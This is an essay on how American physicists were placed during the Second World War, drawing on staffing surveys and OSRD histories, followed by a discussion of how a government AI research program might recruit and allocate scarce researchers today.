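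Los Alamos also sent work to people who stayed where they were. Herrick Johnston, the Ohio State chemist on Oppenheimer's 1942 list, studied liquid hydrogen and deuterium for Los Alamos at his own university from May 1943. Los Alamos used the same arrangement on a much larger scale at Caltech. In November 1944 Oppenheimer learned that the rocket project there had nearly finished its research, and he and Charles Lauritsen arranged for its staff to help with the bomb.

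In the new work, called Project Camel, Caltech's scientists and engineers developed detonators, fuzes and explosive parts, and dropped dummy bombs from aircraft. Caltech already had laboratories, test ranges and suppliers, so Los Alamos would not have to set up its own for this work. Lauritsen divided his time between Caltech and Los Alamos, but the distance still caused trouble. By the spring of 1945 both sides thought they did not understand each other's responsibilities, and Los Alamos set up a liaison office under Edwin McMillan.

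Jerrold Zacharias, a Columbia colleague of Rabi's and an early recruit to the MIT Radiation Laboratory, came to Los Alamos in July 1945. The war in Europe had ended, and he was less needed for radar work. He was to run a new engineering and production division near Albuquerque, because Los Alamos expected to go on making bombs for some time. He had barely organized the division when the war with Japan ended.

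## Where the war placed the physicists, and how the system was judged

The war laboratories rarely counted physicists separately from engineers, chemists and technicians. The best national figures come from Delo's Army survey, *Scientists in Uniform*, which covered civilians as well as soldiers. The American Institute of Physics mailed 8,440 questionnaires to subscribers to its journals, and 6,330 people answered. Each person gave one main kind of work for 1942 to 1945, so someone like Edwin McMillan, who worked on radar, underwater sound and the atomic bomb, appears only once.

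| Main employer or occupation | 1942–45 | Share | 1947 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 2,827 | 45% | 750 | 12% |
| Industry | 1,540 | 24% | 2,542 | 41% |
| Colleges and universities | 1,368 | 22% | 2,405 | 38% |
| Military service | 391 | 6% | 38 | 1% |
| Student | 184 | 3% | 431 | 7% |
| Retired, unemployed and other | – | – | 81 | 1% |

Delo counted any public employment as government work, but did not say how to classify the staff of university laboratories under government contract, such as a physicist who worked for the government at the MIT Radiation Laboratory but was on a university payroll. Many such physicists must have answered "government". Otherwise, federal, state and city agencies would themselves have employed 45 percent of the country's physicists, which is unlikely because OSRD placed most of its research outside the government.

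The shares are more useful than the totals, because about 12 percent of the people on the mailing list were not professional physicists, and nearly a quarter of those who answered the question about education had not completed a degree in physics.

### Radar, the bomb and everything else

The country had about 4,600 physicists at work in the spring of 1941. With later graduates, 5,000 is a reasonable round figure for 1944–45. The table below applies Delo's shares to the 5,000, then uses the laboratories' own staff counts to divide the government group.

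| Work | Dated staff counts | Estimated physicists |
|---|---|---|
| Radar and countermeasures at MIT and Harvard | MIT: 1,189 scientists and engineers (August 1945). Harvard: 212 technically trained staff, mostly not physicists (August 1944) | 500–750 |
| The bomb | Chicago: 715 employees in laboratories and research, including chemists (June 1944). No comparable count for Los Alamos, Berkeley or Columbia | 400–900 |
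| Fuzes, rockets, underwater sound, other OSRD projects and the government's own laboratories | Applied Physics Laboratory: over 700 employees of all kinds (spring 1944). Bureau of Standards fuze project: over 400 of all kinds (last two years of the war). No totals for Caltech, San Diego or New London | 600–1,350 |
| Industry | – | About 1,200 |
| University teaching and research | – | About 1,100 |
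| Armed forces | – | About 300 |
| Students | – | About 150 |

The radar estimate assumes that physicists made up between 40 and 60 percent of MIT's scientists and engineers, with a few dozen more at Harvard. The bomb estimate is the weakest. It assumes that a quarter to a third of Chicago's research staff were physicists, or about 180 to 240 people, and the rest of the range is a guess about the other sites. The third row is what remains of the government group. Some laboratory staff surely answered "university", so the true number of teachers was probably lower than 1,100 and the laboratories' share higher.

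Even with these uncertainties, the radar project at MIT and the bomb project together probably employed well under half of American physicists. Industry, the universities and the armed forces had about as many as all the weapons laboratories combined. The laboratories had recruited the research leaders first, so the leaders were distributed differently, but no count separates them from other physicists.

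The 1,200 physicists counted under industry also include some who worked on the weapons programs. A physicist designing radar at General Electric is counted under industry even if he was working on a set that MIT had developed.

### One in four, three in four and two-thirds

In the spring of 1942, Time (1942) reported that nearly three out of four physicists were working on military problems, up from one in four a year earlier. It gave no source for either figure, and secrecy would have made them hard to check. It also quoted Edward Condon, then at Westinghouse, as saying that the only cyclotrons still running were making radioactive materials for medical research, but Arthur Compton's project was already using particle accelerators at several universities to measure neutrons for the bomb.

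Still, the higher figure is plausible. In Delo's survey, government, industry and military service together made up 75 percent of the physicists. Treating that as the share in war work wrongly includes some industrial physicists who did civilian work, but it also leaves out some university physicists who did military research, so the two errors partly cancel.

Carnegie Science, formerly the Carnegie Institution, estimates that at one point over two-thirds of the country's physicists were working under Bush's supervision. This group is narrower than Time's because it should exclude physicists who worked directly for the Army and Navy or on a company's own war contracts. The estimate is also harder to believe if it means full-time work, because Delo's government and university groups add up to 66 percent. Every physicist in both groups, including the teachers and the staff of the Navy's own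 laboratories, would have had to work for OSRD. The estimate could be right if it includes company physicists on OSRD contracts and professors who worked part-time. It might also be a loose version of Irvin Stewart's 78 percent, which covered only top physicists.

Time also quoted Henry Barton of the American Institute of Physics, who said that war work needed 1,500 to 2,000 more physicists each year and that the schools were producing no more than 500. He must have been counting people without doctorates, because universities awarded only 155 physics doctorates in 1942.

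Together, Barton's and Time's figures help explain why recruiting became so difficult later that year. If three-quarters of 4,600 physicists were already on military work, about 1,150 were not, and many of those were teaching. Adding 500 graduates gives 1,650 people, about one year's growth in demand.

### How the armed forces used physicists

The Army commissioned *Scientists in Uniform* to find out whether the armed forces had wasted scientists on a large scale, as many people said. About 10 percent of the physicists who answered (623 of 6,330) had served at any time during the war. This was the lowest share among the nine fields of science and engineering covered, compared with 15 percent for chemists and 25 percent for biologists.

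Delo rated how well the services had used each person's training. "Excellent" meant that a scientist had worked in his main field, at his own level, for most of his service, and "good" meant that he had done so for at least half of it. "Reasonably satisfactory" meant that he had used related training throughout his service. "Poor" meant that he had used his training only briefly, and "none" meant that he had never used it.

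| Use of training | Physicists | Share of physicists | Share in all nine fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 304 | 52% | 30% |
| Good | 97 | 17% | 15% |
| Reasonably satisfactory | 14 | 2% | 18% |
| Poor | 131 | 23% | 14% |
| None | 35 | 6% | 23% |

Physicists had the highest share of "excellent" ratings of any field. Engineers and psychologists chose their own ratings, but analysts assigned the physicists' ratings from descriptions of their military jobs. A bitter physicist therefore could not simply mark himself as wasted, although the analysts had to rely on his account of the job.

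The Institute's committee estimated that about a quarter of the professional physicists in uniform had started in a poor assignment and then moved to more suitable work with help from scientists inside and outside the services. Delo describes how such mistakes could happen in the reserves. A student whose college trained infantry officers received an infantry commission, and the Army still listed him as an infantry officer even if he later became a physicist.

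How well the services used a scientist also depended on how he entered them. Among scientists in all fields, the services made poor or no use of 48 percent of those they drafted, but only 23 percent of those they commissioned directly from civilian life, often for a particular job. About 39 percent of the physicists had direct commissions, compared with 30 percent of all the scientists, which probably accounts for part of the physicists' good results.

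In September 1944, almost three years after the country entered the war, the War Department finally set up a Technical Detachment to find suitable work for scientists in the enlisted ranks. It placed about 2,000 people.

The survey found 166 physicists whom the services had used poorly or not at all, under 3 percent of those who answered. This suggests that the armed forces probably wasted the skills of only a small part of the profession. But professional societies had fewer young members, so the survey probably missed many recent graduates, and young men were the most likely to be drafted.

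### Baxter's comparison with Britain and Germany

Baxter concluded that the United States had dealt "clumsily" with scientific manpower compared with Britain, but had done far better than Germany. He thought the main American weakness was the lack of a war cabinet that could weigh the needs of the Army and Navy against those of industry and research.

Britain had started earlier and given one ministry more of the work. Before the war, the Ministry of Labour began a Central Register of people with scientific and professional training, and the Royal Society helped compile the list of scientists. The ministry's schedule of reserved occupations kept men in listed jobs out of the forces if they were above a stated age. From May 1940, the ministry could legally direct people to particular work. The novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a physicist, helped it place scientists.

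The United States split this work among the National Roster, the draft boards and the contractors. Baxter was right that the British arrangement was better suited to keeping scientists out of the infantry. OSRD kept nearly everyone for whom it requested deferments, but its leaders spent months in 1944 defending those deferments.

His case is weaker on moving physicists between projects. He gives no example of the British register settling a dispute like the one over Robert Bacher, and the register could not increase the number of physicists in Britain. In a 1968 foreword to Baxter's book, Bush described British war research as fragmented among many groups, though he added that the British made the system work. Under the British system, an American laboratory director might have found it just as hard to get a physicist from another group.

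Germany made its worst mistakes early. Its leaders expected a short war, so they left most academic scientists out of weapons research and drafted scientists by the thousand. Hitler stopped basic radar research in 1940, and it did not resume until 1942. That May, a professor named William Osenberg began reviewing which university researchers could work on the German Navy's problems. The army released several thousand scientists to laboratories in 1943, which Baxter thought was too late to have much effect.

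The United States also put many scientists into uniform (Delo guessed fewer than 50,000, including engineers), so those thousands alone do not prove Baxter's point. The clearest difference is that the NDRC was placing contracts with universities in the summer of 1940, while Germany made little use of its academic scientists until 1942. American physicists were also much less likely than other American scientists to serve in uniform. Baxter's verdict on Germany is therefore convincing, although his evidence covers scientists in general rather than physicists.

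### Insiders and later historians

Baxter wrote OSRD's official history, and Stewart wrote its administrative history, which came out in 1948. Both were insiders who had good access to the facts and good reason to admire the agency. Gross and Sampat repeat a warning from the historian Daniel Kevles that insiders' accounts may reflect the insiders' own plans for postwar science policy. Kevles showed that Bush had helped draft the 1944 letter in which Roosevelt asked him what peacetime science could learn from OSRD. Bush and his allies wanted to head off a rival plan from Senator Harley Kilgore.

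Stewart defended OSRD's habit of giving most of its work to a few strong institutions, writing that the need for speed "hung like a sword" over the NDRC as it chose contractors. The agency's leaders expected criticism for this. Ten states eventually received about 90 percent of its money.

One proposal was to divide the MIT Radiation Laboratory's work among several universities because the laboratory had become too big to run efficiently. The NDRC refused, arguing that a division would make the laboratory less efficient and cause problems with security and coordination. This was probably right for radar, where the people designing transmitters, receivers and antennas had to make them work together. The decision also kept hundreds of physicists away from universities that needed teachers.

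The economists Gross and Sampat consider OSRD a success on the whole, but they describe competition for staff, both inside the agency and with other government research groups, as a persistent problem. When two divisions both claimed work on radar-controlled guns, OSRD settled one dispute by creating a joint project and another by an order from Bush, who had no such power over where physicists worked.

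Their favorable judgment rests mainly on what OSRD produced, including radar sets, fuzes and medicines. This output shows that the system worked well enough to help win the war, but not that it put physicists in the best places, because a country with so many good physicists and so much money might have succeeded with a considerably worse arrangement.

### Whether a shortage of physicists delayed a weapon

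Baxter believed that more young scientists would have sped up OSRD's work, but he named no project that finished late for lack of physicists.

Los Alamos is the most likely place to find a weapon delayed by a shortage of physicists. The laboratory lost time in 1943 because Bacher and Donald Kerst arrived late. This probably did not delay the bomb, because Los Alamos had both types of bomb ready at about the time the plants in Tennessee and Washington State had made enough uranium-235 and plutonium. With more physicists, the laboratory might have developed implosion sooner, but nobody knew how badly the project would need it until the plutonium gun failed.

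The NDRC's doubts about fission explain the slow start of uranium research at least as well as radar's early recruiting does. A particular radar set might well have reached the Navy late if Massachusetts had drafted MIT's experts in 1944.

The shortage may have had more effect on which projects the United States attempted. Gross and Sampat write that OSRD had to divide its people, more than its money, among competing projects. Bush put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because he thought the bomb had a better chance of being ready during the war. With more physicists, he might have tried both. The harm from such choices is very hard to measure because a project that nobody started has no missed deadlines.

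### The Physics Register

After the war, physicists wanted the government to plan for scientists before the next emergency. The American Institute of Physics, the American Chemical Society and M. H. Trytten's office at the National Research Council had all pressed federal agencies to do so, according to the Institute's December 1950 notice *Scientific Manpower*. A formal report went to the War Department in 1947. But the Korean War began in June 1950, and by the end of the year the country was mobilizing again without having decided what to do with its scientists.

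Two months later, Physics Today printed the American Institute of Physics' *The Stockpiling and Rationing of Scientific Manpower*, a speech whose title the speaker admitted was grim. He told representatives of science that scientists had become a major war asset, and that any group's comfort and convenience were trivial compared with the country's survival.

In February 1954 the American Institute of Physics announced its own register of physicists. Its *Physics Register* describes a questionnaire that would take each physicist about twenty minutes. As with the National Roster, clerks would transfer the answers to punch cards, but the Institute would collect the information, keep it up to date and use it for its own purposes. The National Science Foundation would pay most of the cost and receive a duplicate set of cards.

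The Institute expected this to leave the direction of physicists' work in an emergency "primarily" to physicists. It told its members that being listed would protect them against "senseless dislocation and misuse" in a hurried general mobilization. It also expected the draft authorities and the officers who called up reserves to use the listings as a guide.

A register like this might have helped the Army find a physicist it still listed as an infantry officer, or helped a draft board see that a 24-year-old was one of the few people who understood microwave radar. The Institute also had reason to keep its records current, because it planned to use them for directories and statistics in peacetime.

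Physicists made most of the decisions about where physicists worked during the war. When Oppenheimer asked for Bacher, everyone involved knew who Bacher was and how good he was. They disagreed about whether he was more useful at MIT or at Los Alamos, and better punch cards could not have settled that disagreement.

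## The wartime record and a government AI program

In 1940 most of the physicists the NDRC wanted worked at universities, which were usually willing to lend them to the government. In 2026 a few competing private companies employ many of the people who could lead advanced AI research. A government that wanted its own program would have to hire researchers away from these companies or pay the companies to do the work. Someone would then have to weigh rival claims on the same people, as Bush and Conant did.

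The main proposals contain little about who would decide where researchers work. Under present law, the researchers would probably decide most cases themselves by accepting or refusing offers.

### Proposals for a national project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most tasks. Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* reported that the commission stressed partnerships with companies but gave no specific investment strategy. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* criticized the commission for giving almost no detail about a plan that came close to giving the government command of any economic resource it needed. The commission also did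 not explain how the project would find its scientists.

Harris and Harris (2025), of the company Gladstone AI, set out a much fuller plan in *America's Superintelligence Project*, drawing on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including researchers and executives at leading AI companies. They expected the Department of Energy to oversee a national project, but most of the energy and security specialists they consulted doubted that the government could run one day to day. They therefore proposed a public-private partnership that would use companies and researchers already at work.

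Their staffing recommendations are mostly about security. They want a faster and more thorough clearance process, and an executive order that would let companies hire and dismiss people based on background checks. They also want to expand the Limited Access Authorization program, which helps the national laboratories employ foreigners. One senior researcher told them that well over half of the researchers at leading laboratories were born abroad.

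But their chapters on personnel, ownership and funding include no procedure for deciding whether a particular researcher should work for the project or stay at a company. They mention in a footnote that the largest laboratories might merge, which would put many of the competing employers under one organization. The Manhattan District's experience suggests that a merger would only partly help, since Fermi took 22 months to move from Chicago to Los Alamos even though Groves controlled both.

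Other writers disagree about whether the Manhattan Project is a useful model. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, preferred the Apollo program because it involved more of society. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argued that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy. The wartime radar, fuze and rocket laboratories may be a better guide to staffing than the bomb project, because they show several urgent programs competing for the same people.

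### How many people, and what they cost

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who can lead frontier AI research. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on AI hiring, cites a headhunter's estimate that about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model. A recruiter at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said the company had listed the core researchers it wanted in 2024 and came up with a few hundred names. Both figures are recruiters' judgments, much like the judgments OSRD's leaders trusted more than the National Roster's punch cards.

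The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) covers a broader group, the world's top AI researchers. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that the share working in the United States fell from 46.4 percent in 2022 to 34.2 percent in 2025, while China's rose from 27.1 to 40.6 percent. If people who can lead pretraining were divided between the two countries in the same proportion, the United States would have about 170. The real number is probably higher, because American companies have had more computing power to practice with. Even several times that number would be no more than the 350 to 1,000 physicists who could lead a research group in 1941.

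Companies have paid enormous sums for a few of these people. Google spent about $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind today's language models, after he left to start a company. 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), a Chinese account of Google's losses, reports that he left again for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after his return. The next day John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work at Google DeepMind, announced that he was going to Anthropic.

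These are extreme cases, and some of the other reported figures are doubtful. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026) cites press reports of pay packages worth up to $300 million over four years, but notes that Meta's chief technology officer and some of the researchers involved denied reports of $100 million signing bonuses. It also gives a range of $500,000 to $2 million a year for senior researchers at Google DeepMind and repeats The Atlantic's count of more than 80 professors who had left American universities for four AI companies.

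People also change jobs for reasons other than money. According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned his staff that more and more people were joining for the money rather than the company's mission. His warning implies that others had joined for the mission. A government AI program could attract people like them, as Los Alamos did.

Figures on whom governments have recruited are much harder to find. The Washington Examiner opinion article *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* observes that federal agencies and national laboratories have their own AI programs, but that most prominent researchers have gone to a small group of companies. The Genesis Mission, the largest current federal effort, reports its results in terms of projects and institutions, so its reports do not show whether it has hired anyone away from a leading company.

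### A register and a trusted intermediary

Like the National Roster, a register of AI researchers would help more with filling junior posts than with finding research leaders. ByteDance's recruiters could already list the people they wanted, and a federal program would mostly recruit the same kind of people.

A register could be more useful for security clearances. If the Department of Energy kept a list of researchers who had already passed background checks, a program could start hiring from it without months of delay. The list would also help government contractors assign staff to secret work.

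Conant's method of asking the employer for a release before anyone approached the physicist depended on conditions that no longer hold. The government paid both the laboratory that lost the physicist and the one that gained him, and both were working to win the same war. Conant also knew what each laboratory was doing. An AI company that released a senior researcher would lose an advantage over its competitors, and its investors could reasonably ask what they had received in return.

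AI companies also have less power to keep people than wartime employers had. Some use garden leave, paying a departing employee to stay away from a rival for a time. In a forecast of hiring at new AI companies, FutureSearch expects garden leaves of six to 12 months to delay many senior moves. Oppenheimer waited about that long for Bacher, but an AI company can only delay the move. An intermediary today could try to shorten these leaves, or agree with a company on which trade secrets a researcher may use in the new job.

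Harris and Harris cite reports that local governments in China telephoned headhunters who had tried to recruit from the AI company DeepSeek and told them to stop. This protected the employer's claim to its staff without comparing where they would be more useful. An American official who tried the same thing would probably be sued.

It is hard to name anyone who could take Conant's place. The Department of Energy has the necessary clearances, but it would be one of the claimants if it oversaw the program. Conant was not neutral either, since he advised Groves, but he also chaired the committee that DuBridge's laboratory depended on. An outside evaluator might be more acceptable to the companies. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes how the evaluator METR examined confidential evidence inside the company. Anthropic redacted most of the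 evidence that METR found most informative. An intermediary would not have to publish anything, so it could perhaps see as much. It would still need similar access at every competing company, and METR has no authority over where anyone works.

### One site or many employers

Los Alamos brought physicists together because they could not reconcile their measurements from nine universities. AI researchers can share code and use the same computers from different cities, so the main reason to gather them at a single site today is secrecy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that a core team of a few hundred would move to a secure location, in a passage quoted in the prediction market *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*. Harris and Harris favor new buildings far from large cities, because an expert can give away a valuable technique in a ten-minute conversation.

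They admit that some researchers would refuse to leave San Francisco for a remote place under close surveillance, but they suspect that many of the best would come anyway because they see the work as a calling. The wartime record gives this some support. Bethe and Bacher went to New Mexico, but only after long discussions about housing and military control, and Oppenheimer got fewer than half of the physicists he sought. He was recruiting during a world war, and his candidates had no offers of millions of dollars to stay where they were.

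A secure site would also have to decide which foreign-born researchers to admit. The wartime projects were inconsistent, accepting Fermi and Bethe but not Maurice Goldhaber. If half of today's leading researchers were born abroad and a program could clear only half of those, it would lose a quarter of its candidates.

Contracts that let people stay with their employers avoid much of this trouble, and the United States already uses them for AI. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump started in November 2025, applies AI to scientific research. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes more than 15 agencies contributing awards, data and facilities. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. 心智观察所's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) names the lead institutions.

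| Lead institution | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 168 | 60% |
| National laboratories | 87 | 31% |
| Companies | 19 | 7% |
| Nonprofit organizations | 4 | 1% |

OSRD also relied mainly on universities, where many of the leading physicists worked. A program to build the most advanced AI would have to put far more of its money into companies. OSRD found it difficult to rely on companies, because a company working at cost had a strong incentive to keep its best people on its own products. Harris and Harris suggest letting private investors share the profits from models that the project could safely sell. That might persuade a company to sign, but it would not guarantee that the company assigned its best people. The contract could name those people, and the government could refuse to pay if they left the project.

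A government AI program could not easily use contracts to set a pay scale like the one Los Alamos and MIT shared for younger physicists, because American antitrust law generally forbids competing companies to agree on what they will pay their staff. Congress could make an exception for a national project, but researchers would have good reason to oppose it.

### What could replace the draft deferment

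Draft deferment gave young physicists a reason to stay in war research even when the pay was modest. The United States has no draft today, and an AI researcher who turns down a government program can keep a very well-paid job.

The nearest equivalent is permission to live and work in the country. A government could offer foreign researchers quick and secure residence if they joined its program, and immigration officials could grant this without a company's consent. The offer would not attract citizens, and it could work against the program if researchers came to see it as a threat to colleagues who stayed in private companies.

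### If AI does more of the research

All of this assumes that a program would need many researchers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a general instruction while people only supervised.

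IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it was automated, so the company's own product did the grading. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) reports that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

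METR's outside assessment is consistent with this. According to Globaia's summary, its main finding was that the pace at which Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks had likely doubled, with about 80 percent of the speedup due to AI. Most of AI's contribution came from helping researchers. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

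Thomas Kwa of METR argues that other work limits what faster coding can achieve. A team can test more ideas, but finds good ones about as often as before. If the remaining work cannot be sped up or skipped, the limit is

maximum speedup = 1 ÷ share of time spent on other work

A researcher who spends half the day coding can at most double their output, even if AI makes coding instantaneous. If choosing and judging experiments took a tenth of the day and everything else became instantaneous, output could rise at most tenfold.

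Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) agrees that people are still better at choosing problems and knowing which results to trust, but argues that most progress comes from incremental work, which Claude does well, and that Claude's judgment is improving. Anthropic asked its models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. Its best model beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the results are better evidence that the models are improving than that they have better judgment than people.

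For at least the next few years, AI seems likely to take over the work of junior researchers before that of research leaders. The MIT Radiation Laboratory needed perhaps ninety experienced research leaders. If AI could do the work of the rest of the staff, a similar laboratory would need only those ninety leaders. Companies would fight hardest to keep such people, so a smaller program might face fewer but more difficult disputes.

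A government program would also need the AI systems that made such a small staff possible. Los Alamos took Wisconsin's two accelerators but never got Raymond Herb. A government could easily get the researchers without their tools, because a researcher who leaves an AI company cannot take its unreleased models along. Unless the companies also licensed those models to the government, ninety excellent researchers might work more slowly there than they had in their old jobs.
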